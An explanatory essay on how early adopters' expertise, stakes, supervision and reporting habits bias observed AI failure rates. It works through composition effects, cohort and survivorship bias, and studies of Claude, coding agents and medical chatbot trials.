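# Early-adopter selection effects in observed AI deployment failures

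## Early adopters and the record of AI failures

The first people to use a new AI system often understand the technology better than later users do, try it on work where mistakes would do little harm, and monitor it more closely. The number of failures they encounter can therefore be a poor guide to how often the system will fail in wider use. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the way cases enter a data set makes them unlike the cases it should represent.

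The effect matters because the people who decide whether to release AI systems often reason from early use. Suppose a bank lets one department try a chatbot for three months. In several thousand conversations the staff notice a few mistakes, none of them serious, so the bank opens the chatbot to all its customers. The general argument is that a system is safe to release more widely because people have used it many times with few serious failures.

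### From early use to wider release

Engineers in other fields reason the same way. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) describe a common practice in which operators start a new system on a small scale, with reasonable confidence that it is safe enough for that, and then use the safe operation they observe to justify a larger scale.

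*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses the example of a new aircraft type. Flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000 flights, while the type may go on to make 100 million or more. The tests cannot support a claim about the type's whole life, but together with evidence from how engineers built and checked the software, they can support a claim about the first six months, when only a few aircraft are in service. If those six months pass without a failure, they support a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

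AI companies use the term iterative deployment for releasing a system in stages and using what they learn at each stage to decide on the next. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began giving developers and researchers access to its models in June 2020, and later wrote that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent case in which the company paused limited internal use of a long-running model after failures that its tests had not captured, added safeguards, and then restored limited access.

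In a staged release, the developer can choose who gets access first. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* mentions limiting future high-risk models to trusted users or constrained environments. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the first evidence comes from people the company chose because they were unlike the general public.

### What has to hold for the argument to work

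A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, so it means little until both terms are defined. Suppose an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with some independence, deletes the wrong file once in 1,000 tasks. Its failure rate is 0.1% per task, or about 2% per working day for a programmer who gives it 20 tasks a day.

The record also has to be long enough. If nobody has seen a serious failure, the observed rate is zero, which Bishop and colleagues regard as a probably optimistic estimate. For a more cautious figure, suppose each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which medical researchers call the rule of three. When no patient in a trial suffered a given side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse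 effects* recommends using three divided by the number of patients as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk. By the same rule, 3,000 chatbot sessions without a serious failure are compatible with a true rate as high as one in 1,000.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists can also apply the rule to subgroups. If only 60 of the 3,000 sessions in an early AI record came from people without technical training, the record is compatible with a serious failure in one of every 20 sessions for people like them. The large total is not evidence against such a rate unless there is some reason to think that the two groups encounter failures at similar rates.

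A longer record of the same kind would not settle the matter either, because the recorded uses must also resemble future ones. A failure rate's target population is the users, tasks and settings it should describe. For the bank's chatbot, that population is the customers, who have their own questions and ways of asking them, but the trial covered only staff. Bishop and colleagues require that the system and its mode of use stay the same, and that past uses have the same distribution as future ones in every characteristic that can affect whether something goes wrong. For example, a self-driving car's operators cannot treat a summer of driving as a suitable sample for winter. Bishop and colleagues add that small-scale operation makes fair sampling hard, since a single test vehicle cannot visit every region where the later fleet will drive. A pilot with twenty software engineers has the same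 difficulty sampling later uses fairly.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) expresses this point mathematically. It describes the conditions of use as a probability distribution over situations and defines the failure probability relative to that distribution, so the same car has one failure probability in winter and another in summer. Some safety standards accept "proven in use" arguments, which count past operation towards a safety claim. According to the paper, when conditions change, assessors in practice tend either to reuse the whole of the old record or to discard it. The paper proposes giving it partial weight. In its worked example, the assessor is 90% confident that driving in the new season is no more dangerous than in the old one. On that assumption, and with modest prior confidence in the car, 1,000 failure-free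 situations from the old season count as much as about 120 from the new.

That is a steep discount for a change the assessor expects to be harmless. When an AI system is released more widely, the assessor may not even be able to expect that, since the new users may know less than the old ones and use the system for more serious work.

Developers also often update their models, and OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. When a model and its users change at the same time, it is hard to attribute a rise or fall in the failure rate to either change.

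### Who adopts first

The usual terms for early and late users come from the study of how new ideas spread. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Everett Rogers (1983) drew on research into farmers, doctors and villagers, among others. He observed that the number of people who take up an innovation in each period generally follows a bell-shaped curve, with few at first, most in the middle and few at the end. He divided the curve into five categories, with boundaries at the average time of adoption and at whole standard deviations from it (a standard deviation measures how widely the times spread around the average).

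| Category | Share of adopters | Position on the curve | Rogers's sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | More than two standard deviations before the average | "Venturesome": eager to try new ideas and able to bear a loss |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | Between two and one before | "Respectable": the people whom others ask for advice |
| Early majority | 34% | Less than one before | "Deliberate": willing, but seldom the first |
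| Late majority | 34% | Less than one after | "Skeptical": moved by peers or by economic need |
| Laggards | 16% | More than one after | "Traditional": wary of new ideas, with little to spare |

Rogers set the share of each adopter category by convention, dividing a bell curve of adoption times, so innovators make up 2.5% of adopters whatever the technology. He also called the categories ideal types and warned that there are no sharp breaks between them.

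Rogers's account of the innovator matters most for failure records. Innovators like risk, have enough money to absorb the loss when an innovation disappoints, and can understand and apply complex technical knowledge. Rogers held that earlier adopters in general have more education, larger farms or firms, and more knowledge of innovations than later ones, and that they cope better with uncertainty. He found no consistent difference in age. He thought laggards may have good reason to be cautious, because their resources are limited and they need to be fairly sure a new idea will not fail before they adopt it. If that is right, a technology reaches the people whom its failures would hurt most only after others have built up its reputation. According to Rogers, early adopters help build that reputation by passing on their opinion of an innovation to the people around them.

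There are reasons to be cautious about these portraits. Rogers discussed the anthropologist Frank Cancian's argument that people of lower-middle status often adopt sooner than those just above them because they have less to lose. The farm data that Cancian reanalysed split almost evenly on the question. *RAMESES publication standards*, a guide to writing research reviews, quotes a systematic review that found a "lack of empirical evidence for the widely cited 'adopter traits'". Rogers also noted in the fifth edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003) that an organisation may decide to adopt something while the individual employee has little or no say. If a law firm buys an AI assistant early, the early data therefore include its reluctant partners as well as its enthusiasts.

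For studying AI failures, a broader definition of "early adopter" is more useful than Rogers's 13.5% of adopters. Here the term means any person or organisation that uses a technology before most of its eventual users do, which includes Rogers's innovators and much of his early majority. This definition does not assume that early adopters are expert or careful, or that they have little at risk, so these traits have to be checked for each system.

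### Four ways in which early use can differ

Expertise is the most familiar difference. It includes knowledge of the AI system and knowledge of the task, and a person can have one without the other. An experienced programmer may give a coding agent the right files, split a large request into parts and recognise a bad answer at once. A beginner who does none of this would see more failures with the same agent. But experts also attempt harder tasks. Someone who asks an agent to redesign a database may meet more errors than someone who asks it to rename a column, so a record made up of ambitious early projects could overstate the failure rate of ordinary later ones.

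The stakes of a use are how much harm a failure would do if nobody corrected it, and how hard that harm would be to undo. A wrong date in a private list of birthdays has low stakes, but the same mistake in a court filing could make a client lose the case. If AI uses shift towards higher stakes, the early record can be misleading even if the failure rate stays the same, because the rate counts every failure equally. Higher stakes can also change behaviour, since people with more to lose may check the AI's work more or keep it away from the riskiest part of the job.

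Supervision means a person checking a system's output or actions, before or after they take effect. An engineer who approves each command an agent proposes is supervising it, and so is a manager who reads the log at the end of the day. An uncaught failure is a system error that nobody corrects before it takes effect. If an agent proposes to delete a customer database and the engineer refuses, the error has been caught. If the engineer has switched approvals off, the agent deletes the database, and the error is an uncaught failure.

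A record of harm measures the AI system and its supervisors together. If an agent makes a serious error in 2% of tasks, users who catch 95% of those errors experience an uncaught failure in one task in 1,000, while users who catch half of them experience one in 100. A tally of harmful incidents from the first group would make the same agent look ten times safer than a tally from the second. Supervision could also improve as a product matures, for instance if the developer adds warnings or blocks dangerous actions by default. Later users would then be better protected than early adopters.

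Finally, early and late use can differ in which failures get recorded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. The same question applies to AI, since a user who does not recognise a false answer will not report it. Even a recorded failure can lack the detail needed to interpret it. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They argue that a log that marks both only as failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst tries to use it cautiously. They also point out that a safe outcome after the car brakes does not show that braking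 was necessary. Close supervision of an AI agent creates the same gap, because once a person steps in, nobody sees what the agent would have done next.

Each of these differences can make the early failure rate higher or lower than the later one, and they can have opposite effects in the same data. Technically minded users may prevent many failures and also report nearly all of those that remain. When less experienced people join, complaints per user could fall while uncaught failures rise. The direction of the bias is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the system and the kind of failure counted.

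## How a change in users alters the failure rate

A system's overall failure rate is a weighted average. To calculate it, sort the users into groups, multiply each group's share of use by that group's failure rate, and add up the results:

*R* = *s*₁ × *r*₁ + *s*₂ × *r*₂ + …

Here *s*₁ is the first group's share of all tasks, *r*₁ is the fraction of its tasks that fail, and *R* is the overall failure rate. If the shares change, *R* can change even when every group's failure rate stays the same. This is a composition effect, a change in the overall failure rate caused only by a change in the mix of users, tasks or settings.

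For uncaught failures, each group's rate is the chance of an error times the chance that nobody catches it. If the system makes an error in a fraction *e* of a group's tasks, and people catch a fraction *c* of those errors, then

*r* = *e* × (1 − *c*)

The fraction *c* is the share of errors that users catch, not the share of outputs they check. Someone who glances at every answer but notices few of the mistakes has a low *c*.

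### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent has two kinds of user, with the following invented rates.

| User | Tasks with an error | Errors caught | Tasks with an uncaught failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| Novice | 15% | 40% | 9% |

Novices encounter three times as many errors as experts and miss six times as large a share of them, so their rate of uncaught failures is 18 times as high.

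In early use, experts carry out 80% of the tasks, and the overall rate of uncaught failures is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 9%, or 2.2%. Later the agent becomes popular and experts carry out only 20% of the tasks, so the rate rises to 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 9%, or 7.3%. The rate has more than tripled, although the system is unchanged and nobody has become less careful. In a log of all errors, caught or not, the rate would rise proportionally less, from 7% to 13%.

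In the early record, novices carry out a fifth of the tasks but already account for about four fifths of the uncaught failures (1.8 of the 2.2 percentage points). An analyst would see this warning only by splitting the record by type of user, and only if it held enough novice tasks to give a usable rate.

Now suppose that high-stakes tasks rise from 2% to 10% of use, and that experts and novices are equally likely to bring them. Out of 10,000 early tasks, 200 are high-stakes and 2.2% of those fail uncaught, giving 4.4 serious failures. Out of 10,000 later tasks, 1,000 are high-stakes and 7.3% of those fail uncaught, giving 73. Serious failures grow about 17-fold because high-stakes tasks are five times as common and each is 3.3 times as likely to fail uncaught.

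That result depends on who does the high-stakes tasks. If experts did all 1,000 of the later high-stakes tasks, 5 failures would go uncaught, and if novices did them, 90 would. The example also assumes that people check high-stakes work no more closely than other work.

Real changes in the mix may be smaller than this one, but they can happen within months. In a March report on the use of its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on its consumer site between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Part of the fall in coursework came from students' winter holidays, and new sign-ups brought in more casual users. A failure rate measured in November would therefore cover a somewhat different set of tasks from one measured in February.

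### When early use looks worse than later use

If the system stays the same and only the shares of the two groups change, the direction of the bias depends on which group has the higher failure rate. In the example, novices have the higher rate, so early use makes the system look too safe. Experts could have the higher rate if they attempt harder work, and early use would then make the system look too dangerous. The March report gives some support for the idea that experts attempt harder work, since its longer-standing users wrote prompts that take more schooling to understand.

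Suppose the experts in the example bring harder projects and meet errors in 30% of their tasks instead of 5%. If they still catch 90% of the errors, 3% of their tasks end in an uncaught failure, well below the novices' 9%. As the share of novices grows, the share of tasks with an error falls from 27% to 18%, while the share with an uncaught failure rises from 4.2% to 7.8%. A developer who counted only errors would mistakenly think that failures were becoming less common.

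Errors can also be harder to spot in more difficult tasks. If the experts catch only 60% of their errors on these projects, 12% of their tasks end in an uncaught failure. The overall rate then falls from 11.4% to 9.6% as novices join, so the early record overstates the danger of later use.

Early users, like Rogers's innovators, may also take more risks, such as letting an agent work unattended. With the original figures, though, careless checking alone could not reverse the bias, because experts who caught no errors would have an uncaught failure rate of 5%, still lower than the novices'. To reverse it, their risk-taking would also have to cause more errors, for instance because they gave the agent longer jobs or access to more of their files.

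Finally, early users often get an immature product. If the first version makes four times as many errors as the later one for both groups, the overall rate of uncaught failures falls from 8.8% to 7.3%. The change in users still pushes the rate up, but the improvement in the system outweighs it. The two effects would roughly cancel out if the first version made 3.3 times as many errors.

| Invented case | Tasks with an error, early and later | Tasks with an uncaught failure, early and later |
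|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7%, 13% | 2.2%, 7.3% |
| Experts attempt harder tasks | 27%, 18% | 4.2%, 7.8% |
| Experts attempt harder tasks and catch only 60% of errors | 27%, 18% | 11.4%, 9.6% |
| Original users, but the early version makes four times as many errors | 28%, 13% | 8.8%, 7.3% |

### Separating the mix from other changes

The users and the system usually change at the same time. Suppose the share of experts falls from 80% to 20%, as in the original example, while the developer halves the error rate for everyone. The experts' uncaught failure rate falls to 0.25% and the novices' to 4.5%, yet the overall rate rises from 2.2% to 3.65%. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

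The same thing happened on the discussion site Reddit. Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, found that the average comment was about 14% shorter in 2014 than in 2008. But people who had joined in 2008 were writing comments about 16% longer than in their first year. Comments from people who joined in later years also grew longer after an initial drop. The average fell because people who joined later tended to write shorter comments, and there were many more of them.

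In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide up such differences, and *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) gives the formula. The composition part multiplies the change in each group's share by the average of its old and new rates. The rate part multiplies the change in each group's rate by the average of its old and new shares. In the example with the improved system, the formula attributes a rise of 3.83 percentage points to the change in users and a fall of 2.38 points to the improvement, which add up to the observed rise of 1.45 points.

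Using averages is a convention. At the old rates, the change in users would account for 5.1 points, and at the new rates for only 2.55, because extra novices add fewer failures when the system is better. An analyst who reports such a split should say which rates were used. Oaxaca and Sierminska note that the method has the advantage of needing only each group's share and rate. A company could therefore publish enough for outsiders to do the calculation without releasing any individual user's records.

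In a June report, Anthropic (2026) made a similar split for autonomy, meaning how much of the decision-making people leave to Claude. On a five-point scale, autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, than in its chat and Cowork products. About a third of the gap came from the different mix of things people were making, and the rest came from people delegating more when making the same kind of thing. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, compared with a single prompt in Claude Code. These figures measure delegation, not failures, but they show that task mix can explain less than half of a gap. Some of the remaining two thirds may also reflect differences between users, since the split was by type of output and the people who choose Claude Code may differ from those who choose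 chat.

Even when an analyst has the right groups, a group's failure rate can fall for several reasons. Suppose the novices' uncaught failure rate in the example drops from 9% to 4.5% over a year. The developer may have halved the system's error rate, or the system may be the same and the novices may have learned to catch 70% of its errors instead of 40%. The second case would be learning by doing, in which a user's results improve through the user's own experience.

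It is also possible that nobody improved. Perhaps half of the novices had a failure rate of 4.5% from the start, and the other half had a rate of 13.5% and gave up. The average among those who remain would then be 4.5%. This is survivorship bias, the distortion caused by leaving people who gave up out of the data.

The three explanations lead to different forecasts for the next group of novices. If the system improved, it should help them from their first day. Under the other two explanations, they will start with a 9% failure rate. They may then improve if the earlier novices learned from experience, or many may leave if the earlier improvement came entirely from people leaving.

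Reddit also provides an example of survivorship bias. The average number of posts per active user rose with time since joining because people who posted less tended to leave sooner. When Barbosa and colleagues grouped users by how long they eventually stayed, they found that the frequent posters had posted often from the beginning. But people who wrote long comments also tended to leave sooner, so the users who leave can seem the least committed by number of posts and the most committed by comment length. For AI systems, the users who leave might be beginners who get poor results or ambitious users whose projects kept failing. Either group's departure would lower the measured failure rate, though for different reasons.

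### Why one snapshot cannot tell the causes apart

Companies often have data from only one period. Anthropic's March report covers one week in February 2026, in which people who had signed up at least six months earlier had more successful conversations than newer users. This could reflect learning by doing or a cohort effect, meaning a lasting difference between people who joined at different times, for example because the earlier users were more technical. Survivorship bias is also possible, since the data excluded people who had signed up a year earlier and then stopped using Claude. Anthropic compared users within narrowly defined tasks, so the advantage is unlikely to come simply from differences in the tasks they brought, but the company acknowledges that the other explanations remain open.

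The difficulty comes from a simple identity:

time since sign-up = calendar date − sign-up date

In a snapshot taken on a single date, the users with a year's experience are exactly those who signed up a year earlier, so no calculation can separate the effect of that experience from the effect of being the kind of person who joined then.

Repeated snapshots help less than one might expect. Health researchers have the same problem when they try to separate the effects of age, year of birth and year of measurement (reviewed in Bell, 2020, *Age Period Cohort analysis*). Even with many years of data, infinitely many combinations of the three trends fit equally well.

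Suppose yearly records for an AI system show that newcomers always start with an uncaught failure rate of 9%, and that each user's rate then falls by one percentage point a year. People may be learning from experience while the system and newcomers' starting skill stay the same. Or nobody may be learning, and the system may be improving by one point a year for everyone while each year's newcomers are one point worse at using it than the previous year's. Both explanations produce identical records.

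The two explanations would have different consequences if the developer stopped updating the system. Under the first, existing users would keep improving and newcomers would still start at a 9% failure rate. Under the second, existing users would stop improving and the next year's newcomers would start at 10%.

Bell argues that no statistical technique can choose between such explanations without an assumption from outside the data, and that researchers should state theirs openly. If they know one of the three trends, they can work out the other two. Software developers have an advantage over researchers who study ageing, because they know when they changed the system. If a developer doesn't change a model or its interface for several months, it may be reasonable to assume that the calendar date had little effect of its own, although events such as school holidays can still change the tasks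 people bring.

### Following the same users through a model change

The problem affects only straight-line trends. Bell points out that data can reveal sudden effects, and the release of a new model is a sudden event. If a researcher follows the same people across the release, their sign-up dates stay the same and they have only a few days' more experience afterwards. A sharp drop in their failures at that point is therefore more likely to come from the new model than from learning or a change of users, provided they keep bringing similar tasks.

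*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to study how people practise for rated competitions. It follows 1,712 users who were active both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compares their habits in other months with their habits in the month before the release. These users did not move towards the style of practice that the paper associates with the AI era. If that style became more common overall, newcomers are the more likely reason.

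The study measured habits rather than failures, but it also shows a general limit of the method. The paper does not run the comparison for the 204 users who had joined since the release of Copilot, an earlier AI coding assistant, because their records from before ChatGPT were too short. Established users have the longest "before" periods, but forecasts about wider use mostly concern newcomers.

People who are followed over time may also leave or change their behaviour. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer to complete tasks. Its next experiment began in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten developers from the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while 47 newly recruited developers took 4% less (METR, 2026).

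The 95% confidence intervals are too wide to establish that the returning developers had improved greatly or that new ones lagged behind. They run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. The returning developers also had better tools and more experience, so their results cannot be used to separate the two effects. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR calls the data an unreliable signal and thinks they probably understate the tools' benefit.

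Researchers can isolate the system's contribution by running old requests on the new model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture with an image generator. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of its successor, DALL-E 3. By default, a language model rewrites each prompt before DALL-E 3 uses it, but the researchers suppressed most of this rewriting in one version. People using that version produced closer matches than people using DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced only about half of that gain. The rest came from how people with the better model changed their prompts, for example by writing longer ones. Those prompts brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2.

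A developer who tests a new model on early users' saved requests would therefore miss any changes people make once they have the new model. Those changes helped in this experiment, but people might also respond to a better model by checking its output less. The experiment could not show what happens over months, because each person used one model for a single session of up to 25 minutes.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) notes that results for a new model may also depend on what users learned from earlier ones. For instance, if an older model was bad at spreadsheets, its users may have stopped asking for them, so the first weeks after an upgrade would include too few spreadsheet requests to show that the new model handles them well. Some experimenters discard the first part of a trial to give users time to adjust. The paper warns that this changes what the trial measures, because the later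 data reflect the users' adaptation as well as the model. It advises companies to decide beforehand which of the two they want to measure.

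## User expertise and success with AI

In the invented example, novices had 18 times the experts' rate of uncaught failures. Most of the gaps researchers have measured are much smaller, and depend a good deal on what counts as expertise and how much help the product gives.

### Long-standing users of Claude

The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, the company's regular report on how people use Claude, covers a sample of one million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. The conversations come from Claude.ai, the consumer site, and the interface developers use to build Claude into their own products.

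Since November, people had begun to use Claude.ai for a wider variety of tasks. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19%. Anthropic also estimated the value of the work by matching each task to an occupation and using US wages for that occupation. The average value fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90, mostly because people asked more simple factual questions, such as sports results, and because coding work was moving from the site to the developer interface.

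The fall is small, and the move of coding work would have caused some of it even if the same people had kept using Claude. Anthropic regards it as consistent with an adoption curve in which early adopters favour a few high-value uses and later adopters bring many others. Its figures on individual requests fit that account. Requests about AI research, manuscript revisions and start-up fundraising tended to come from people who had signed up long before, while requests for haikus, sports scores and party food tended to come from new users.

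This drift doesn't show that later use is safer, because wages are a poor measure of stakes. Personal tasks can have high stakes, such as checking whether two medicines are safe together. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic found that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when medical questions, emotional support and investment advice also become more common.

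Anthropic's March report compared newer users with people who had signed up at least six months earlier. It used a measure introduced in January, in which Claude judges from each transcript whether the conversation succeeded. By this measure, the longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a particular company, and about 4 points when Anthropic also controlled for the Claude model people had chosen, their country, and whether they were using it for work, study or personal reasons.

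A gap of this size would have a modest effect on the overall success rate. If longer-standing users' share of conversations fell from 80% to 20%, overall success would fall by 3 points (0.6 × 5). The gap for complete beginners could be larger, because the newer group also includes people with five months' experience.

Anthropic warns that self-selection and survivorship bias, as well as learning, could explain the gap. Longer-standing users also went back and forth with Claude more and handed over whole tasks less often, the opposite of what the company had suggested a year earlier.

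The June edition gives no new estimate of the success gap. It repeats that early adopters were highly technical and adds that the most recent users bring lower-wage tasks.

### Novices and experts in Claude Code

Time since sign-up is only a rough measure of expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures it more directly, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model rated the user's expertise in each session on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them.

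The rating applies to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a Python script must enforce and they notice when it mishandles an unusual case.

A Claude model also judged whether people had achieved what they set out to do. For a verified success, the transcript also had to contain at least one piece of firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, and accounted for whether the user worked in software.

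| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success in sessions that ran into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned, in sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Many sessions succeeded only in part or left no firm evidence, so the low rates of verified success do not mean that most sessions failed. A session "ran into trouble" if the transcript showed a clear problem, such as an error, a failed test or repeated attempts at the same thing. It counted as abandoned if it then failed without producing any code.

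Troubled sessions at the top of the expertise scale had about twice the average estimated value of those at the bottom, and Anthropic suggests that novices get stuck on routine problems while experts get stuck on hard ones. Hard problems should be harder to recover from, so the table may understate how much expertise helps, unless the adjustment for value already accounts for this.

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate users, so an influx of novices could raise the failure rate noticeably, but a shift from expert to intermediate users would barely change it. If novices went from 10% to 50% of sessions, the share of sessions without even partial success would rise from about 10% to about 16% at the rates in the table.

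### Similar success outside software

In the same study, people outside software did almost as well as software engineers. A Claude model inferred users' occupations from clues such as file names, the documents they mentioned and their vocabulary, and was told not to treat coding itself as a sign of a coding job. For example, a lawyer who wrote a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts would count as a lawyer. The model could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

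People in software-related occupations reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other occupations. In sessions that produced code, the rates were 34% and 29% for verified success, and 89% and 88% for at least partial success. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software workers, but Anthropic notes that this may be because managers are more likely to tell Claude when they have what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

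Management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups outside software during the seven months. Success rates still rose both inside and outside software, and the five-point gap did not widen. These results are evidence against the simplest version of the early-adopter concern, in which a coding tool works well for programmers but starts to fail when other professions adopt it.

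The results also fit the expertise ratings. A lawyer knows what a contract should contain, so they can tell whether the script has found the right clauses even if they can't read the code. A developer who splits early users into "technical" and "non-technical" to predict how newcomers will fare may therefore miss the more important difference, how well users understand the task.

However, lawyers who were using a coding agent by April 2026 were probably unusual in their profession. They had heard of the tool and thought of a use for it, so they may have been early adopters too. Their success is weak evidence about what would happen if a law firm gave the agent to everyone. Anthropic also could not see what people did with the code afterwards. A script can pass its tests and still leave client files open to anyone on the internet, and a programmer is more likely than a lawyer to notice.

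### Judging expertise and success from the same transcript

Claude rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, so one rating may have influenced the other. People tend to look competent when a session goes well, but the same person may look like a novice if Claude keeps misunderstanding a request and they have to keep retrying.

Even a mild tendency of this kind could produce a large gap. Suppose expertise makes no difference in 100 sessions, 25 of which end in verified success, and the model labels the user a novice in 40% of the successful sessions and 60% of the others. There would then be 55 novice sessions with 10 successes, a rate of 18%, and 45 other sessions with 15 successes, a rate of 33%. Those rates are close to the ones Anthropic found. The size of the real gap therefore doesn't rule out this error, though the calculation doesn't show that the gap is an illusion.

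The definitions of expertise and success also overlap. Asking for tests can raise a user's expertise rating, and passing tests are evidence of success, so people who habitually ask for tests could score higher on both even if their code were no better. The looser measure of success avoids this overlap because it does not require firm evidence, and novices did worse on that measure too.

The ratings could also understate the gap. If a program has a hidden fault, a novice may miss it and thank Claude, which counts towards verified success, while an expert may notice it and complain, which counts as evidence of failure.

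Anthropic compared its classifications with automatic records, such as whether any code had changed, and with a stronger model's judgement, which agreed in most sessions. But the stronger model could share the same bias if it read the same transcripts. It would be more informative to rate expertise from the opening request alone, before anything has gone well or badly, or to ask people about their experience beforehand.

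The March comparison avoids the problem because sign-up dates come from account records, and it showed a gap of only 3 to 5 points. Occupation should also depend less on how well a session went, and it too made little difference. But neither sign-up date nor occupation measures knowledge of the task, which could still have a larger effect than these gaps suggest.

### Members of the public with medical questions

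In a randomised trial, researchers can set tasks with known answers and decide who uses AI. Bean, Payne and colleagues reported such a trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). It tested large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, with 1,298 UK adults in groups that reflected the national population.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers scored the named conditions against lists of relevant conditions from four other doctors. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they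 would normally use at home. Most of the control group used an internet search or their own knowledge.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than the people using models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

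To find out where the exchange failed, Bean and colleagues checked how often the models' replies included a relevant condition anywhere in the conversation.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the rate fell by about 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

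Performance fell during the conversations partly because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message described only part of the problem, and in 7 of those 16 the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The models' responses were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from a model to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

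The larger loss came afterwards, when participants decided which suggestions to believe. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Tests without human participants did not reveal the problem. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Its results also did not indicate which scenarios real people would find difficult.

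The participants received £2.25 for acting out a written scenario. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a scenario can convey and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully, although fear might make it harder to think. The trial did not compare members of the public with doctors, so it cannot show how much medical expertise would have helped.

Some evidence suggests that even a little expertise helps people use AI much more successfully. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those with access to a language model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students knew enough medicine to judge the model's suggestions, although the trial's cases and scoring differed from those in the UK trial.

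Expertise does not entirely remove the problem. Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models helped novices, unlike the participants in the UK trial. Novices with models outperformed novices without them, but did worse than the models alone on many of the tests.

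### Newer medical systems

The UK trial took place between August and October 2024, so its models are now old. Later research suggests that a system can recover much of the missing information by asking for it. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif et al., 2026) describes a Google study that ran in the Fitbit health app from June 2025 to April 2026, in which 13,917 people discussed their own symptoms with one of five randomly assigned versions of an AI system.

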